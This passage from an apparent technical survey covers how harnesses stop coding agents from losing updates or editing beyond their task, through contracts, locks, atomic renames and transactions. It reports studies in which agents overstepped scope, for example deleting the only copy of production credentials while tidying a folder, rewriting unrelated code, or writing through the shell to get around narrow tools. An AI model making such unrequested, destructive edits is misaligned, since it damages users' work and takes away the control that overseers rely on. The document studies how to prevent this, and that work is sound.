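Zheng and colleagues fixed the deletion hazard in two steps. They first added a condition that no job refers to the file. This worked when the new reference was in place before the deletion began. But when the deletion overlapped with adding the reference, all 100 trials ended with a deleted file that a job still needed. The deletion could check the condition against a snapshot of the data from before the reference took effect, much like write skew.

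The second step was to require any program that adds a reference or deletes the file to lock the file's row first. If a job is in the middle of adding a reference, the deleting program waits for it to finish, checks the references with a new statement, and leaves the file in place. None of the 200 trials with a new reference ended in an unsafe deletion, whether or not the addition overlapped the deletion, and the median deletion time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The problem returns if any program adds references without taking the lock.

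### Predicates for files

ShiftGuard worked on database rows, so applying its results to files is an inference. A row has named fields, and a database can test them and change the row in one statement. A harness that guards files has to extract the facts from text and needs some other way to keep them true until the write finishes. The sixteen operations also had fixed rules that the researchers could write down in advance. For an open-ended task such as "make the migration faster", nobody can list everything a correct edit depends on.

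Predicates seem most practical for narrow, repeated operations. In the earlier example, an agent may turn off the east backend only if west.conf has the west backend switched on. A harness could read that setting before it accepts the write, so changes to comments or timeouts in west.conf would no longer block it. But if agents A and B submit their writes at the same moment, both checks can pass before either write lands, leaving both backends off and the service down. As with the deleted file, the harness would have to take the same lock before checking each write.

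A harness can also combine the two kinds of guard. It accepts a write if nothing in the read set has changed. If something has changed, it tests the write's predicate, or refuses the write if it has none. This removes benign blocks for operations that have predicates and keeps the stricter rule for everything else. But when a file has changed, the operations with predicates are exposed to any hazard those predicates don't cover, including the three that a version guard would have stopped. A team might therefore allow predicates only for files in which most changes are harmless, such as logs and project notes, and keep version stamps for files like schema.sql.

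## Limits on what an edit may change

Suppose a user asks agent A to add a progress message to migrate.py, and nobody else is working in the repository. A adds the message, but it also deletes a comment about date formats and renames two tests in tests.py. Every version stamp matches and every search returns the same results as before, so all the guards described so far accept the changes. Those guards test whether the agent's view of the files is current, not whether its changes stay within what the user asked for.

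Stale copies and out-of-scope edits are independent problems. An agent can do exactly what the user asked and still erase a colleague's newer text if its copy of the file is out of date. It can also make changes nobody wanted even when its copy of every file is current. Scope is harder to check than freshness because the harness needs a statement of what the edit may change, and users rarely write one.

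### Edits outside the request

Agents sometimes exceed their task even when the request is harmless. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four products to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but another, .env.old, held the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the products deleted it. Across 500 scenarios, between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included an out-of-scope action, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, had the lowest rates.

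Agents make many unrequested changes inside the file they were asked to edit. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents filled in the missing code of a function. They modified an unrelated file in at most 3% of runs, but altered the function's existing description in 2% to 59% of runs, depending on the agent and model. A list of permitted files would have caught almost none of these changes. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

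Small changes of this kind also add up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the frontier models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

### The edit contract

RevGuard is a system for editing documents with language models that checks scope and freshness together. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REVGUARD*, attach a contract to each edit:

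C = (v, R, W, A, B, P)

- v is the base version, the state of the workspace from which the agent starts.
- R is the read set.
- W is the write set, the files that the edit is meant to change.
- A is the set of allowed files, which must include everything in W.
- B is a budget, the largest number of lines that may change.
- P is a set of passages that must survive, each tied to a file and compared character by character.

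The base version v deals with freshness, and W, A, B and P deal with scope. Since v covers the whole workspace, a change to any file, even one the agent never read, forces the agent to refresh or give up. This is more likely to block harmless edits than checking only the files the agent read.

The budget and the protected passages constrain the proposed result, whereas a predicate guard tests the files before the write. A line limit suits a small, well-defined edit but is a crude measure for most programming tasks, because a large patch isn't necessarily excessive. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 7,660 successful agent patches by reverting each block of changed lines in turn and rerunning the task's tests to see whether the block was necessary.

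On one of the two benchmarks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. About 11% of the agents' blocks of code were unnecessary, compared with 14% of the developers', although a stricter check reversed that small difference. A size limit based on developers' patches would have rejected many of the agents' patches largely for adding tests.

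### From contract to commit

Chen and colleagues illustrate the contract with a paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which the author writes commands such as `\title{...}` in a text file. The user wants to change the title from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper", keep the author and all of the body, and make the smallest possible edit. The contract contains:

- v: the version of the workspace that the agent observed
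- W and A: main.tex
- B: 2 changed lines
- P: `\author{Ada Researcher}`, `\label{sec:introduction}` and `\label{sec:method}`

The budget is presumably 2 because a diff counts a replaced line as one line removed and one added. The edit then goes through these steps.

1. The agent reads the workspace, and RevGuard installs the contract.
2. The agent stages its edit, which means that the new text goes into a holding area and the shared files stay as they are. From now on the agent can't swap the contract for a weaker one.
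3. The agent asks for a preview. Ordinary code checks that only main.tex has changed, that at most two lines differ, and that the three passages are still there.
4. If everything passes, the preview returns an identifier derived from the base state, the contract and the staged text.
5. The agent asks to commit and supplies the identifier. RevGuard commits the staged text only if the identifier still matches and the workspace hasn't changed.

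The identifier is needed because the staged text can change between the preview and the commit. Suppose the preview succeeds, and a later edit to the staged text deletes `\label{sec:method}`. If RevGuard recorded only that a preview had succeeded, it would commit the altered text unchecked. With the identifier, the altered text no longer matches, so the agent has to restore the label and request a new preview. If a co-author instead revises a section of main.tex after the preview, the workspace is no longer at version v and the commit fails, which prevents a lost update.

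Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up servers from configuration files, has a similar rule for plans that a user saves and applies later. A saved plan includes the serial number of the state it was based on, according to the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. When the user applies the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest one.

### Writing the contract

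Few users would write out such a contract for every edit, so RevGuard produces it from the instruction in three stages.

First, a language model called the compiler reads the instruction and part of the workspace and proposes a contract. Ordinary code rejects a proposal that is malformed or protects text the files don't contain, and the compiler gets one chance to repair it. A second model, the verifier, then reads the same material and the proposal and returns its own version. In the tests, the compiler was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the verifier was GPT-5 mini.

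Finally, fixed code combines the two versions. It puts the file lists into a standard form, splits long protected passages into separate items, and calculates an exact line budget where it can. It keeps the compiler's protections for files that the agent may write, so the verifier can't accidentally remove them. The exception is a passage that the instruction says to replace. If the compiler had protected `\title{A Baseline Paper}`, for example, the code would drop that item because the contract would otherwise forbid the edit the user wanted.

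The agent that makes the edit has no part in writing or enforcing the contract. Abdo and Brom (2026) tested a workflow on their own projects in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, and their results show why this separation is useful. Each task listed the files it could change, and after each block of tasks the main agent compared the folder with those lists. It had instructions to stop if it found an undeclared change. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most of them came from users' requests during the work or from the environment, so the agents had rarely overstepped, but the main agent stopped in only four of the 11 cases.

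### Contracts that are too broad or too narrow

A contract that is too broad lets unwanted changes through, and one that is too narrow blocks the edit the user asked for. A model can't avoid the first error if the limits appear nowhere in its input. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether an agent's proposed action is within the user's request. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't mention that other people's files were off limits.

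When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers' rate of approving out-of-scope actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The actions were mostly operations such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, but a compiler that has to derive a contract from a vague request lacks the same information. The instruction in RevGuard's title example states what has to stay, so it is easier to compile into a contract than many everyday requests.

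Narrow contracts often result from a rule that is almost right. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a model that wrote a check to stop patches from tampering with tests. The check rejected any change to an `__init__.py` file, although such files are also an ordinary part of Python source code. In one of RevGuard's tests, the compiler protected the line `\title{Dummy title} %TODO Please add`, which includes a comment after the title. The fixed code didn't recognise this longer passage as the text to be replaced, so it left the protection in place. One agent refused the edit, and another kept the old title in a comment and failed the task.

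Finer limits make this error more likely. In *Claim Plane*, each agent declares before it starts which files or parts of files it will change. It can also list places it may need to change later, but listing them doesn't give it permission to do so. When the agent tries to change one, the system checks the request against the other agents' current claims and extends the agent's permissions if there is no conflict. The permissions can therefore start narrow and grow without giving the agent control over its own limits.

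A follow-up study of *Claim Plane* shows how hard it is to predict where agents will need to write. A planning model wrote declarations for 30 pairs of programming features, and agents attempted each pair three times. In 46 of the 90 runs, the system stopped an agent for trying to write somewhere neither list covered. In 45 of those cases, the declaration named the right file but not the right part of it, and 15 of the attempted changes were within ten lines of a declared region. When the system reserved every listed place from the start, no run stopped for this reason, but the two agents' claims overlapped so often that they had to work one after the other in 87 of the 90 runs.

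For ordinary code, setting permissions by whole file seems more practical than setting them by line range, even though it allows unwanted edits within a file. Marking passages as protected can prevent such edits to the most important parts.

A contract can also omit a file that the task requires. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives each file one of four roles: editable, inspect-only, protected or required. With the required role, a contract can require a test to change along with the code, which RevGuard's contract can't do. On 40 maintenance tasks in a company's repository, agents given these roles made 22 unnecessary edits, compared with 56 without them, and missed 34 expected edits, compared with 62. The roles were only advice in the agent's context, and each task ran once per condition.

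Some of the remaining failures in that study came from boundaries that were too narrow. Eun and colleagues identify three ways to handle an agent that finds it needs a file outside its boundary. The system can keep the agent within the original boundary, let it ask a person or another agent for an extension, or let it widen the boundary itself and record the reason. The last option gives up most of the protection, since an agent making an unrequested change can usually supply a reason for it.

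### Tests with planted faults

Chen and colleagues' main test had 144 episodes, each a complete attempt at one task. They used 12 tasks from two LaTeX projects, two editing models and three kinds of contract, and ran each combination twice. In every episode the test software planted a fault, such as a change to an unrelated file or the loss of a protected passage. The researchers had already confirmed that each fault would make the task fail and that the intended edit would pass.

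No planted fault reached the committed files in any of the 144 episodes. The agents completed 46 of 48 tasks with contracts from the compiler alone, 46 of 48 with compiler contracts that the verifier had reviewed, and 44 of 48 with contracts the researchers wrote by hand.

The lower score for handwritten contracts is consistent with tight limits causing refusals, but the evidence is thin. In one of the four failures, the agent noticed a fault and safely withdrew its edit without finishing the task. The other three failures came from miswritten citations or reaching the step limit.

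A larger test used 30 new tasks, three editing models, five methods and two repeats, for a total of 900 runs. After reviewers asked for a comparison with Git, Chen and colleagues added 180 runs of the same tasks using a three-way merge. The table shows both sets of runs.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults committed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file replacement | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Exact patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
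| Content-bound patch | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git three-way merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract from the compiler alone | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by the verifier | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The content-bound patch, which ties the edit to existing text, did little better than the patch without a guard. This is what one would expect if most faults concern scope rather than freshness.

In the Git runs, the agent's and the collaborator's changes started from the same commit, and Git tried once to combine them. The agent reached the merge in 176 of 180 runs, and Git merged cleanly every time. In the 36 runs that tested concurrent changes, Git completed every task and committed no faults. In the other 144 runs, it completed 17 tasks and committed 123 faults. It failed every run in which the fault exceeded the line budget, changed a file outside the write set or broke something in another file.

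Git could not have done better on those tasks because it had no information about what the user wanted. Every clean merge ended in either a completed task (53) or a committed fault (123), so the agents' editing was not the problem in these runs. The same two outcomes account for 178 of the 180 runs with unguarded patches. The low completion rates therefore mostly reflect how often the researchers planted a fault that the method couldn't detect, not how often the method would fail in ordinary use. Unlike the patches and the merge, the contracts also gave the agents a preview that exposed the fault and a chance to repair it.

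The 900-run test was inconclusive under the conditions Chen and colleagues had set in advance. One condition required complete protection in all 180 runs with a reviewed contract. In one run, the verifier twice returned a passage to protect that didn't match the file because it contained extra backslashes. RevGuard blocked the edit before it started, so the document was unharmed, but the condition failed. A corrected version discards such passages and set up valid contracts in all 48 of its test runs. The error didn't recur in those runs, so only a replay of the verifier's original reply tested the correction directly.

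The verifier's benefit is also uncertain. In the main test, it reviewed 48 contracts, and the number that allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions rose from 24 to 31. No contract became worse or lost a protection. Yet the agents completed no more tasks with the verifier in the main test, and ten fewer in the larger one. The verifier accounted for only about 7 cents of the $4.02 spent on those 48 episodes, so cost is not the main argument against it.

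All these tasks were small LaTeX edits whose results a program could check. The contracts had rules for the kinds of fault the researchers planted, so the zeros show that the enforcement works, not that contracts would stop every unwanted change in a large code repository.

A contract also doesn't show that the permitted change is correct. In a test of the corrected version, an agent had to change a section heading but instead changed a comment at the top of the file that contained the same words. The preview accepted the edit because it stayed within two lines and kept every protected passage. *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates* (Bai and Cai, 2026) describes a system that also limits where each step may write, and lists plausible but wrong values in permitted places among the errors that the system doesn't catch.

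### Tools that can make only the permitted change

A harness can give the agent a tool that can change only the requested value, instead of inspecting the finished edit. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), the model names a field in a configuration file and its new value, and ordinary code makes the change. The goal is to leave every byte outside that value as it was, including comments and the order of the fields. If the field is missing or ambiguous, the tool rejects the edit rather than guessing. With this approach, there is no need to list passages that must survive, but the first version handles only single values, such as the number of copies of a service to run.

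Do and colleagues tried a similar approach with program code. One of their tools could replace only the body of a single function. They combined it with other narrow tools and written guidelines, and selected the relevant ones for each task. With the agent framework smolagents, the rate of unintended changes to functions fell from 11.9% to 0.3%. With OpenHands, it fell only from 16.9% to 10.7%. Agents in OpenHands could still bypass the narrow tools by using the general file editor and the shell.

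## Making the check and the write one step

A guard can make a correct comparison and still allow a lost update if the file changes between the comparison and the write. Suppose a harness asks the user to approve every edit:

```
if hash(file) != expected:
    return "refused"
if not ask_user(change):
    return "declined"
write(file, new_text)
```

Suppose an agent reads version 7 of migrate.py and then sends a whole-file write. The harness confirms that the file's hash still matches version 7, shows the user the change, and waits for approval. The user approves it ten minutes later, but by then a colleague has saved version 8, which contains a date fix. The harness overwrites version 8 with the agent's text, deleting the fix.

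Security researchers call this interval a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe it for agents that operate web browsers. A program observes the state s_c at one moment, and its action a takes effect later, in state s_u. The action goes wrong if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u),

where Bind(a, s) is whatever the action refers to in state s. For a whole-file write, that is the text the write replaces. Here the guard checked version 7 and the write replaced version 8.

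The risk grows with the length of the gap. At the rate used earlier for read sets, 0.1 changes per file per hour, the chance of a change is about 1.7% during a ten-minute dialog and about 3 in 10 million during a gap of 10 milliseconds. Changes don't always come at random times, though. A formatter that runs whenever somebody saves a file is much more likely to hit a short gap, and so is an attacker who can time a change.

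### Checking again before the write

The remedy is to repeat the comparison after the user approves and let nothing run between that comparison and the write. Claude Code's Edit tool did this, according to the blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*. The post is an outsider's account, and it matches the stricter rules in force until July 2026. The tool checked once before it showed the dialog, so that users didn't review an edit that was bound to fail, and again after the user approved, to protect the file.

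The code had a comment against using asynchronous operations between the second check and the write. At an asynchronous operation, a program pauses the current task and may run another, such as a second agent's edit. Without one, no other task in that part of the harness can run between the check and the write. The operating system can still run other programs, however, so an editor or formatter could save the file in that interval.

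The same kind of gap can affect permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the project's trust dialog. Only two of the 39 papers Rashidi reviewed were mainly about gaps between check and use.

One of the first studies of the problem in agents was Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They looked at pairs of tool calls in which the first reads something and the second relies on it. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. They took the tasks from an existing set of 97, leaving out prompt-injection tasks and tasks with a single tool call, and judged by hand that 56 of them contained a possible gap. They then tried three countermeasures with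 the model GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's prompt reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor halted the agent before any pair of calls that a language model had marked as risky. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It judged the tools by their descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan.
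- Fused tools ran a risky pair of calls as one operation, so the model did no reasoning in between. In the Slack tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three combined, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, because on 66 tasks the number of vulnerable runs fell only from about eight to about five, which is too small a drop to tell much. The 12% also looks low given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 56 tasks is also about eight.

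None of the three countermeasures compares versions. A tool that combines the check and the write leaves less time for the file to change between them, but combining them doesn't make the tool refuse the write if the file does change.

Jiang and colleagues later tested ten open-source browser agents, and every one failed on at least one kind of page change. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was reasoning. Their remedy records changes to the page during the reasoning and cancels the action if there were any. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. It can't remove the gap, because browsers give an outside program no standard way to freeze a page. Programs that write files have more tools for closing the gap.

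### What file systems offer

Operating systems provide three operations that help a harness protect a write.

**Create only if absent.** A program can have the operating system create a file, or fail if the file already exists. The operating system checks for the file and creates it in a single step, so this is a true compare-and-swap, but only when the expected stamp is "absent".

**Atomic rename.** A program that writes directly into an existing file can leave it half-written if it crashes. It is safer to write the new text to a temporary file on the same file system, flush it to disk, and then rename it to migrate.py. A program that opens migrate.py then gets either the complete old text or the complete new text. Arch Linux's copy of the manual also describes two special forms of rename on Linux. RENAME_NOREPLACE fails if the target exists, and RENAME_EXCHANGE swaps two paths in one step.

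A program can lock a file so that other programs that ask for the same lock have to wait. The Linux manual page *flock(2)* warns that these locks are only advisory, so a program with permission to write to the file can ignore them.

A harness that uses both a lock and a rename can still lose an update:

1. The harness takes the lock and finds that the hash of migrate.py matches version 7.
2. The person's editor, which doesn't use the lock, saves version 8.
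3. The harness renames its temporary file to migrate.py.

The rename succeeds because it doesn't test the contents of the file it replaces. RENAME_NOREPLACE wouldn't help, since it tests only whether a file exists. If all agents write through harnesses that take the lock, the lock makes the comparison and the rename one step for them. An editor or any other program that ignores the lock can still change the file in the short gap between the comparison and the rename.

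The lock should be on a separate file that nobody ever replaces, because a lock made with flock applies to the file a program has opened and doesn't follow the name. Suppose agent B opens migrate.py and waits for the lock while agent A, which holds it, renames a new file into place. When A releases the lock, B gets a lock on the old file. A third agent can then open the new migrate.py and lock that, so both agents think they hold the only lock.

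RENAME_EXCHANGE lets the harness catch a change made between the check and the write. After the swap, the replaced file still exists under the temporary name, and the harness can hash it. If the hash matches version 7, the harness deletes the file. Otherwise it still has the person's version 8 intact and can ask the user what to do. The agent's text is already in migrate.py by then, whereas a compare-and-swap would have prevented the write.

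### Resilient Write

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Write*, describe a tool server for coding agents that combines several of these operations. They built it after an incident in April 2026. A content filter silently rejected an agent's report because it contained the opening characters of an API key, and the agent sent the same text five more times. The server's write tool has four phases:

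1. It checks the precondition. In "create" mode it refuses to replace an existing file. The caller can also supply the SHA-256 hash it expects the current file to have, and a mismatch produces the error "stale_precondition".
2. It writes the new text to a temporary file, which must not exist yet, and flushes it to disk.
3. It reads the temporary file back and compares its hash with that of the intended text.
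4. It renames the temporary file over the target.

Phase 3 catches truncated or corrupted text, and phase 4 prevents a half-written target. The protocol protects less well against lost updates, because it checks the expected hash first, renames last, and holds no lock in between. If the person saves the file during phase 2 or 3, the rename erases their change. Repeating the hash check just before the rename, with a lock held across both, would close this gap for agents that use the lock and shorten it for other programs. The expected hash is also optional, and an overwrite without one has no protection against lost updates.

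Agyemang and colleagues ran 186 automated tests on the server. Their test of the expected hash changes the file before calling the write tool and confirms that the tool rejects the write. The tool would pass this test no matter how long its gap was. A test of the gap would have to change the file between phase 1 and phase 4.

In a separate benchmark that also used a companion server for reading, the test software changed a file while the model was reading it in parts. Eleven of 13 models handled the resulting error in all three trials.

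Agyemang and colleagues also estimate the probability of data loss at 5% for plain writes and 0.1% for their tool. The estimates are based partly on a language model's ranking of how severe each failure is, so they are weak evidence of how often either method loses data in practice.

### Changes to several files

Resilient Write has no transactions across files. If an agent has three files to write and crashes before the third, each file is intact but the set is inconsistent. A refused write can also leave files inconsistent. Suppose agent B renames the column "email" in schema.sql and migrate.py, but a person has just saved migrate.py. A guard that checks each file separately accepts the change to schema.sql and refuses the one to migrate.py. Each decision is correct on its own, but the migration now refers to a column that no longer exists.

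A harness can avoid this by committing the files as one unit:

1. It stages the new texts outside the shared files.
2. It takes the lock and compares the stamps of every file the agent read or wants to change.
3. If any stamp differs, it releases the lock and leaves all the shared files as they are.
4. If all the stamps match, it writes a journal entry that lists each file with its old and new hash, and flushes the entry and the staged texts to disk.
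5. It renames the staged files into place one by one.
6. It marks the journal entry as finished and releases the lock.

The harness has to finish all the comparisons before the first rename. *Aegis OS* describes a test with ten batches of changes, each containing a conflict. The full system left the shared files untouched every time. With the advance check of all files switched off, all ten batches were half-applied. The tests targeted this check, so they show that it's necessary but not how often such conflicts happen.

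The journal deals with crashes. If the harness crashes before the entry is complete, no shared file has changed, and it can throw the staged texts away. If the crash comes later, the harness goes through the listed files when it restarts:

- A file with the new hash is finished.
- A file with the old hash still needs its rename.
- A file with any other hash has changed since the crash, so the harness should stop and ask the user.

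The operating system releases a crashed program's lock automatically, so every harness has to look for unfinished journal entries before it starts a new commit.

Some systems also keep a journal of work awaiting approval. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a journal that records who made each proposed operation, the target path, the hash of the file it was based on and the new content. The system commits the operations as a transaction and can reverse them with inverse patches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for agents. YoloFS keeps its journal and staged files on disk, and after a crash it replays the journal to rebuild the agent's uncommitted work.

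Even with a journal, other programs can still see a half-finished set of renames. A test run that starts partway through may load the new schema.sql with the old migrate.py. Programs that take the lock before reading avoid this. RENAME_EXCHANGE also works on directories, so a harness could prepare a complete copy of the folder and swap the two in one step. However, the swap would also remove anything a person had saved in the old folder since the harness made the copy.

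Slow checks reopen the gap between the check and the write. While Aegis OS runs its compiler check, other agents may change the shared files. It therefore merges their changes twice, once before the compiler runs and once at the commit. With the second merge switched off, all ten test edits that arrived between the first merge and the commit were lost.

The second merge can produce a combination of changes that the compiler never checked. In the example of the renamed function, another agent could add a call to the old name while the compiler was running. A stricter harness would run the compiler again whenever the second merge brought in new changes.

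### Waiting for earlier work

A commit can pass every check while another agent is still working on a change that will conflict with it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a transaction wait until earlier work on the same resources has finished.

Each transaction gets a number, its epoch, which fixes its place in the order. Adapters, small pieces of code around the tools, record what the transaction reads and what it would change. When all its calls have returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction, and it can't add any more reads or changes. Each resource r also has a frontier, a number that the orchestrator raises once no work from an earlier epoch can still arrive at r. A sealed transaction T with epoch e(T) may commit only when

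frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or would change.

If an earlier transaction changes something T has read while T is waiting, T aborts and tries again.

Suppose agent B starts renaming the column in schema.sql at epoch 4, and agent A starts at epoch 5 on a migration step that uses the old name. A finishes first, and a plain check of its read set would pass because B hasn't written anything yet. Under Atomix, A has to wait for B, and B's commit then makes A's copy of schema.sql stale. A aborts and rewrites the step with the new name.

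Local file writes can stay staged until the commit. Atomix also holds back actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. In tests, it blocked all 500 messages from aborted work and delivered all 500 valid ones.

In another test, four agents tried to cancel or modify the same retail orders, with a pause for planning between reading and writing. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 100 trials with each method:

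| Method | Conflicting changes per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No transactions | 4.97 | 0 ms |
| Lock held during each tool call | 4.91 | 0 ms |
| Lock held for the whole task | 0 | 112 ms |
| Optimistic check before the write | 0 | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms |

Locking each call did almost nothing, because the lock was free while the agent planned. The optimistic check was as safe as Atomix, but it worked by rejecting stale writes, which the agents then had to redo. Atomix allowed about five conflicts per run when Mohammadi and colleagues removed either its record of reads or its rule about stale reads.

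Another test made tool calls fail at random while GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks. At a 30% failure rate, the agent completed 57% of tasks with Atomix and left no stray or duplicate changes. With a method that restored a saved checkpoint and replayed the work, it completed 53%, or one task fewer. With the other methods, it completed between 0% and 7%.

A final test combined conflicts, failures and messages that couldn't be unsent. At a 10% failure rate, Atomix finished 84% of runs cleanly, compared with 82% for the optimistic check and 81% for a lock on the whole task. These differences were not statistically significant. For a harness that only edits files, the simpler optimistic check is probably good enough, unless agents often have to redo a lot of work.

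The main Atomix tests used customer-service tasks and simulated orders, so they don't show how it performs on a code repository. The prototype runs in a single process and isn't fully safe against crashes. It also relies on its adapters to list the right resources. When they listed too few, the system committed conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials.

### Writes that bypass the guard

A guard protects only the writes that pass through it. Atomix covers calls that go through its adapters, and a check in an edit tool covers edits made with that tool. Coding agents also change files by running shell commands, formatters, package installers and build scripts. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of those reports, one cause was that the rules on the harness's own file tools didn't apply to shell commands.

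Zhong and colleagues conclude that the protection has to cover every operation on every file the agent can access, and that the agent must not be able to turn it off. Inspecting a command isn't enough, because its text often doesn't show which files it will change. For instance, a build command runs whatever the project's build script contains.

One way to meet this requirement is to put the control in the file system. YoloFS is a layer between the agent's programs and the real files. Every command the agent runs uses it, so the agent's changes stay staged until the user commits them, whichever program made them. In six speed tests, YoloFS was at most 2% slower than the file system beneath it.

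Zhong and colleagues also tried 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as a formatter or a build, deleted or overwrote files as a side effect. The real files were unharmed in all 11. Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks, and in the other three the changes stayed staged for the user to reject.

Aegis OS instead uses the operating system's sandbox to stop the agent's programs from writing to the shared files, so their changes stay in the agent's private copy. At the commit, the harness finds the changed files by comparing that copy with the version the agent started from, regardless of which program changed them. This works only if the coding agent sends its file operations and shell commands through Aegis OS, so whoever sets it up has to disable or intercept the agent's built-in tools.

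With either system, as with worktrees, the harness still has to compare stamps at the commit. Formatters should run on the staged text before that comparison, because running them on the shared files after the commit adds another write that no guard has checked.

To test its own set-up, a team can have somebody edit a scratch file and then ask an agent to change that file in each of the ways it normally would, including through the formatter and the build. If any of the agent's changes reaches the shared copy without being refused, the guard doesn't cover that route.

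## What happens after a write is refused

When a database refuses a transaction, the program that sent it runs the same code again, usually in under a second. An agent has to reason again, which can take minutes, and its user pays for the tokens twice. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes Foundation, a wiki maintained by agents at the database company Chroma, where a batch of edits can take several minutes. The agents search and reason to find the pages they need, so a full restart repeats that search too.

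### The cost of another attempt

Let p be the chance that an attempt ends in a conflict, and E the expected number of attempts. Every task needs one attempt, and with probability p it is then back where it started, so

E = 1 + pE, which gives E = 1 / (1 − p).

In the earlier example of an agent that holds 40 files for 15 minutes, p was 63%. The expected number of attempts, E, is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.63), or about 2.7, and the 15-minute task takes about 41 minutes on average. With the earlier formula for p, E equals exp(nrT), so it grows exponentially with the size of the read set and the length of the task.

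| Files in the read set | Chance of a conflict per attempt | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 40 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 92% | 12 |

This assumes that the agent starts from scratch each time, learns of the conflict only at the end, and can retry without limit. It also assumes that every attempt has the same risk of conflict, whatever happened before. A column rename happens only once, so a second attempt may be safer than the first, but two agents working on the same feature will probably collide again.

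The easiest assumption for a harness to change is that the agent starts over after a refusal. If the agent instead keeps its context and needs only five minutes to read the changed file and repair its edit, each of these shorter attempts has a 28% chance of a conflict, and the average total time falls from 41 minutes to 19.

STORM refuses single writes and leaves the agent's context intact. When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of agents from two to eight, the total time for 16 repositories stayed at about 13 hours, while the share of tests passed rose from 38% to 70% and the cost rose from $199 to $429. They didn't report how much of the cost came from refusals, but the refusals evidently didn't cancel out the benefit of more agents.

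### Retries that can't succeed

Resending a refused edit is useless if the agent hasn't reread the file. *fix* (anandgupta42, 2026), a correction to a coding agent built on OpenCode, reports that one user's agent retried 782 times on a single file. An earlier bug report for the same program recorded 984 refused edits in seven days, with up to 295 in a row within five minutes. The agents kept sending the same edit without rereading the file.

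anandgupta42 found a fault in the guard itself, although the bug report had suggested that formatters and similar tools were changing the files. The guard compared the file's modification time with a read time taken from the program's own clock. On networked drives and on Linux running inside Windows, the two clocks could disagree, with a median gap of 0.65 seconds, so the guard treated unchanged files as modified. This fault accounted for 54% of 4,500 errors logged over two days. The fix stores the file's modification time when the file is read, so both times come from the same clock.

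The way a harness records a failed call can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Adding the failed call and its error message to the context, as harnesses normally do, raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54 when the models had four candidate actions. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, which suggests that the models were copying text from their context more than misreading the error.

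Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call's text with a description written by the harness removed 76% of the effect. Coding agents run on far larger models, where the effect is probably weaker, though the 295 consecutive failures show that long loops happen.

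After a failed call, agents switch tools more often than they retry. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports on three agent set-ups in which the researchers made tool calls fail. The agents called the same tool again after 18% to 24% of failures, called a different tool after 33% to 68%, and finished without another call after 11% to 49%. After a refused edit, switching tools could be the right choice if the new tool reads the file, or the wrong one if it is a shell command that writes the file without a check.

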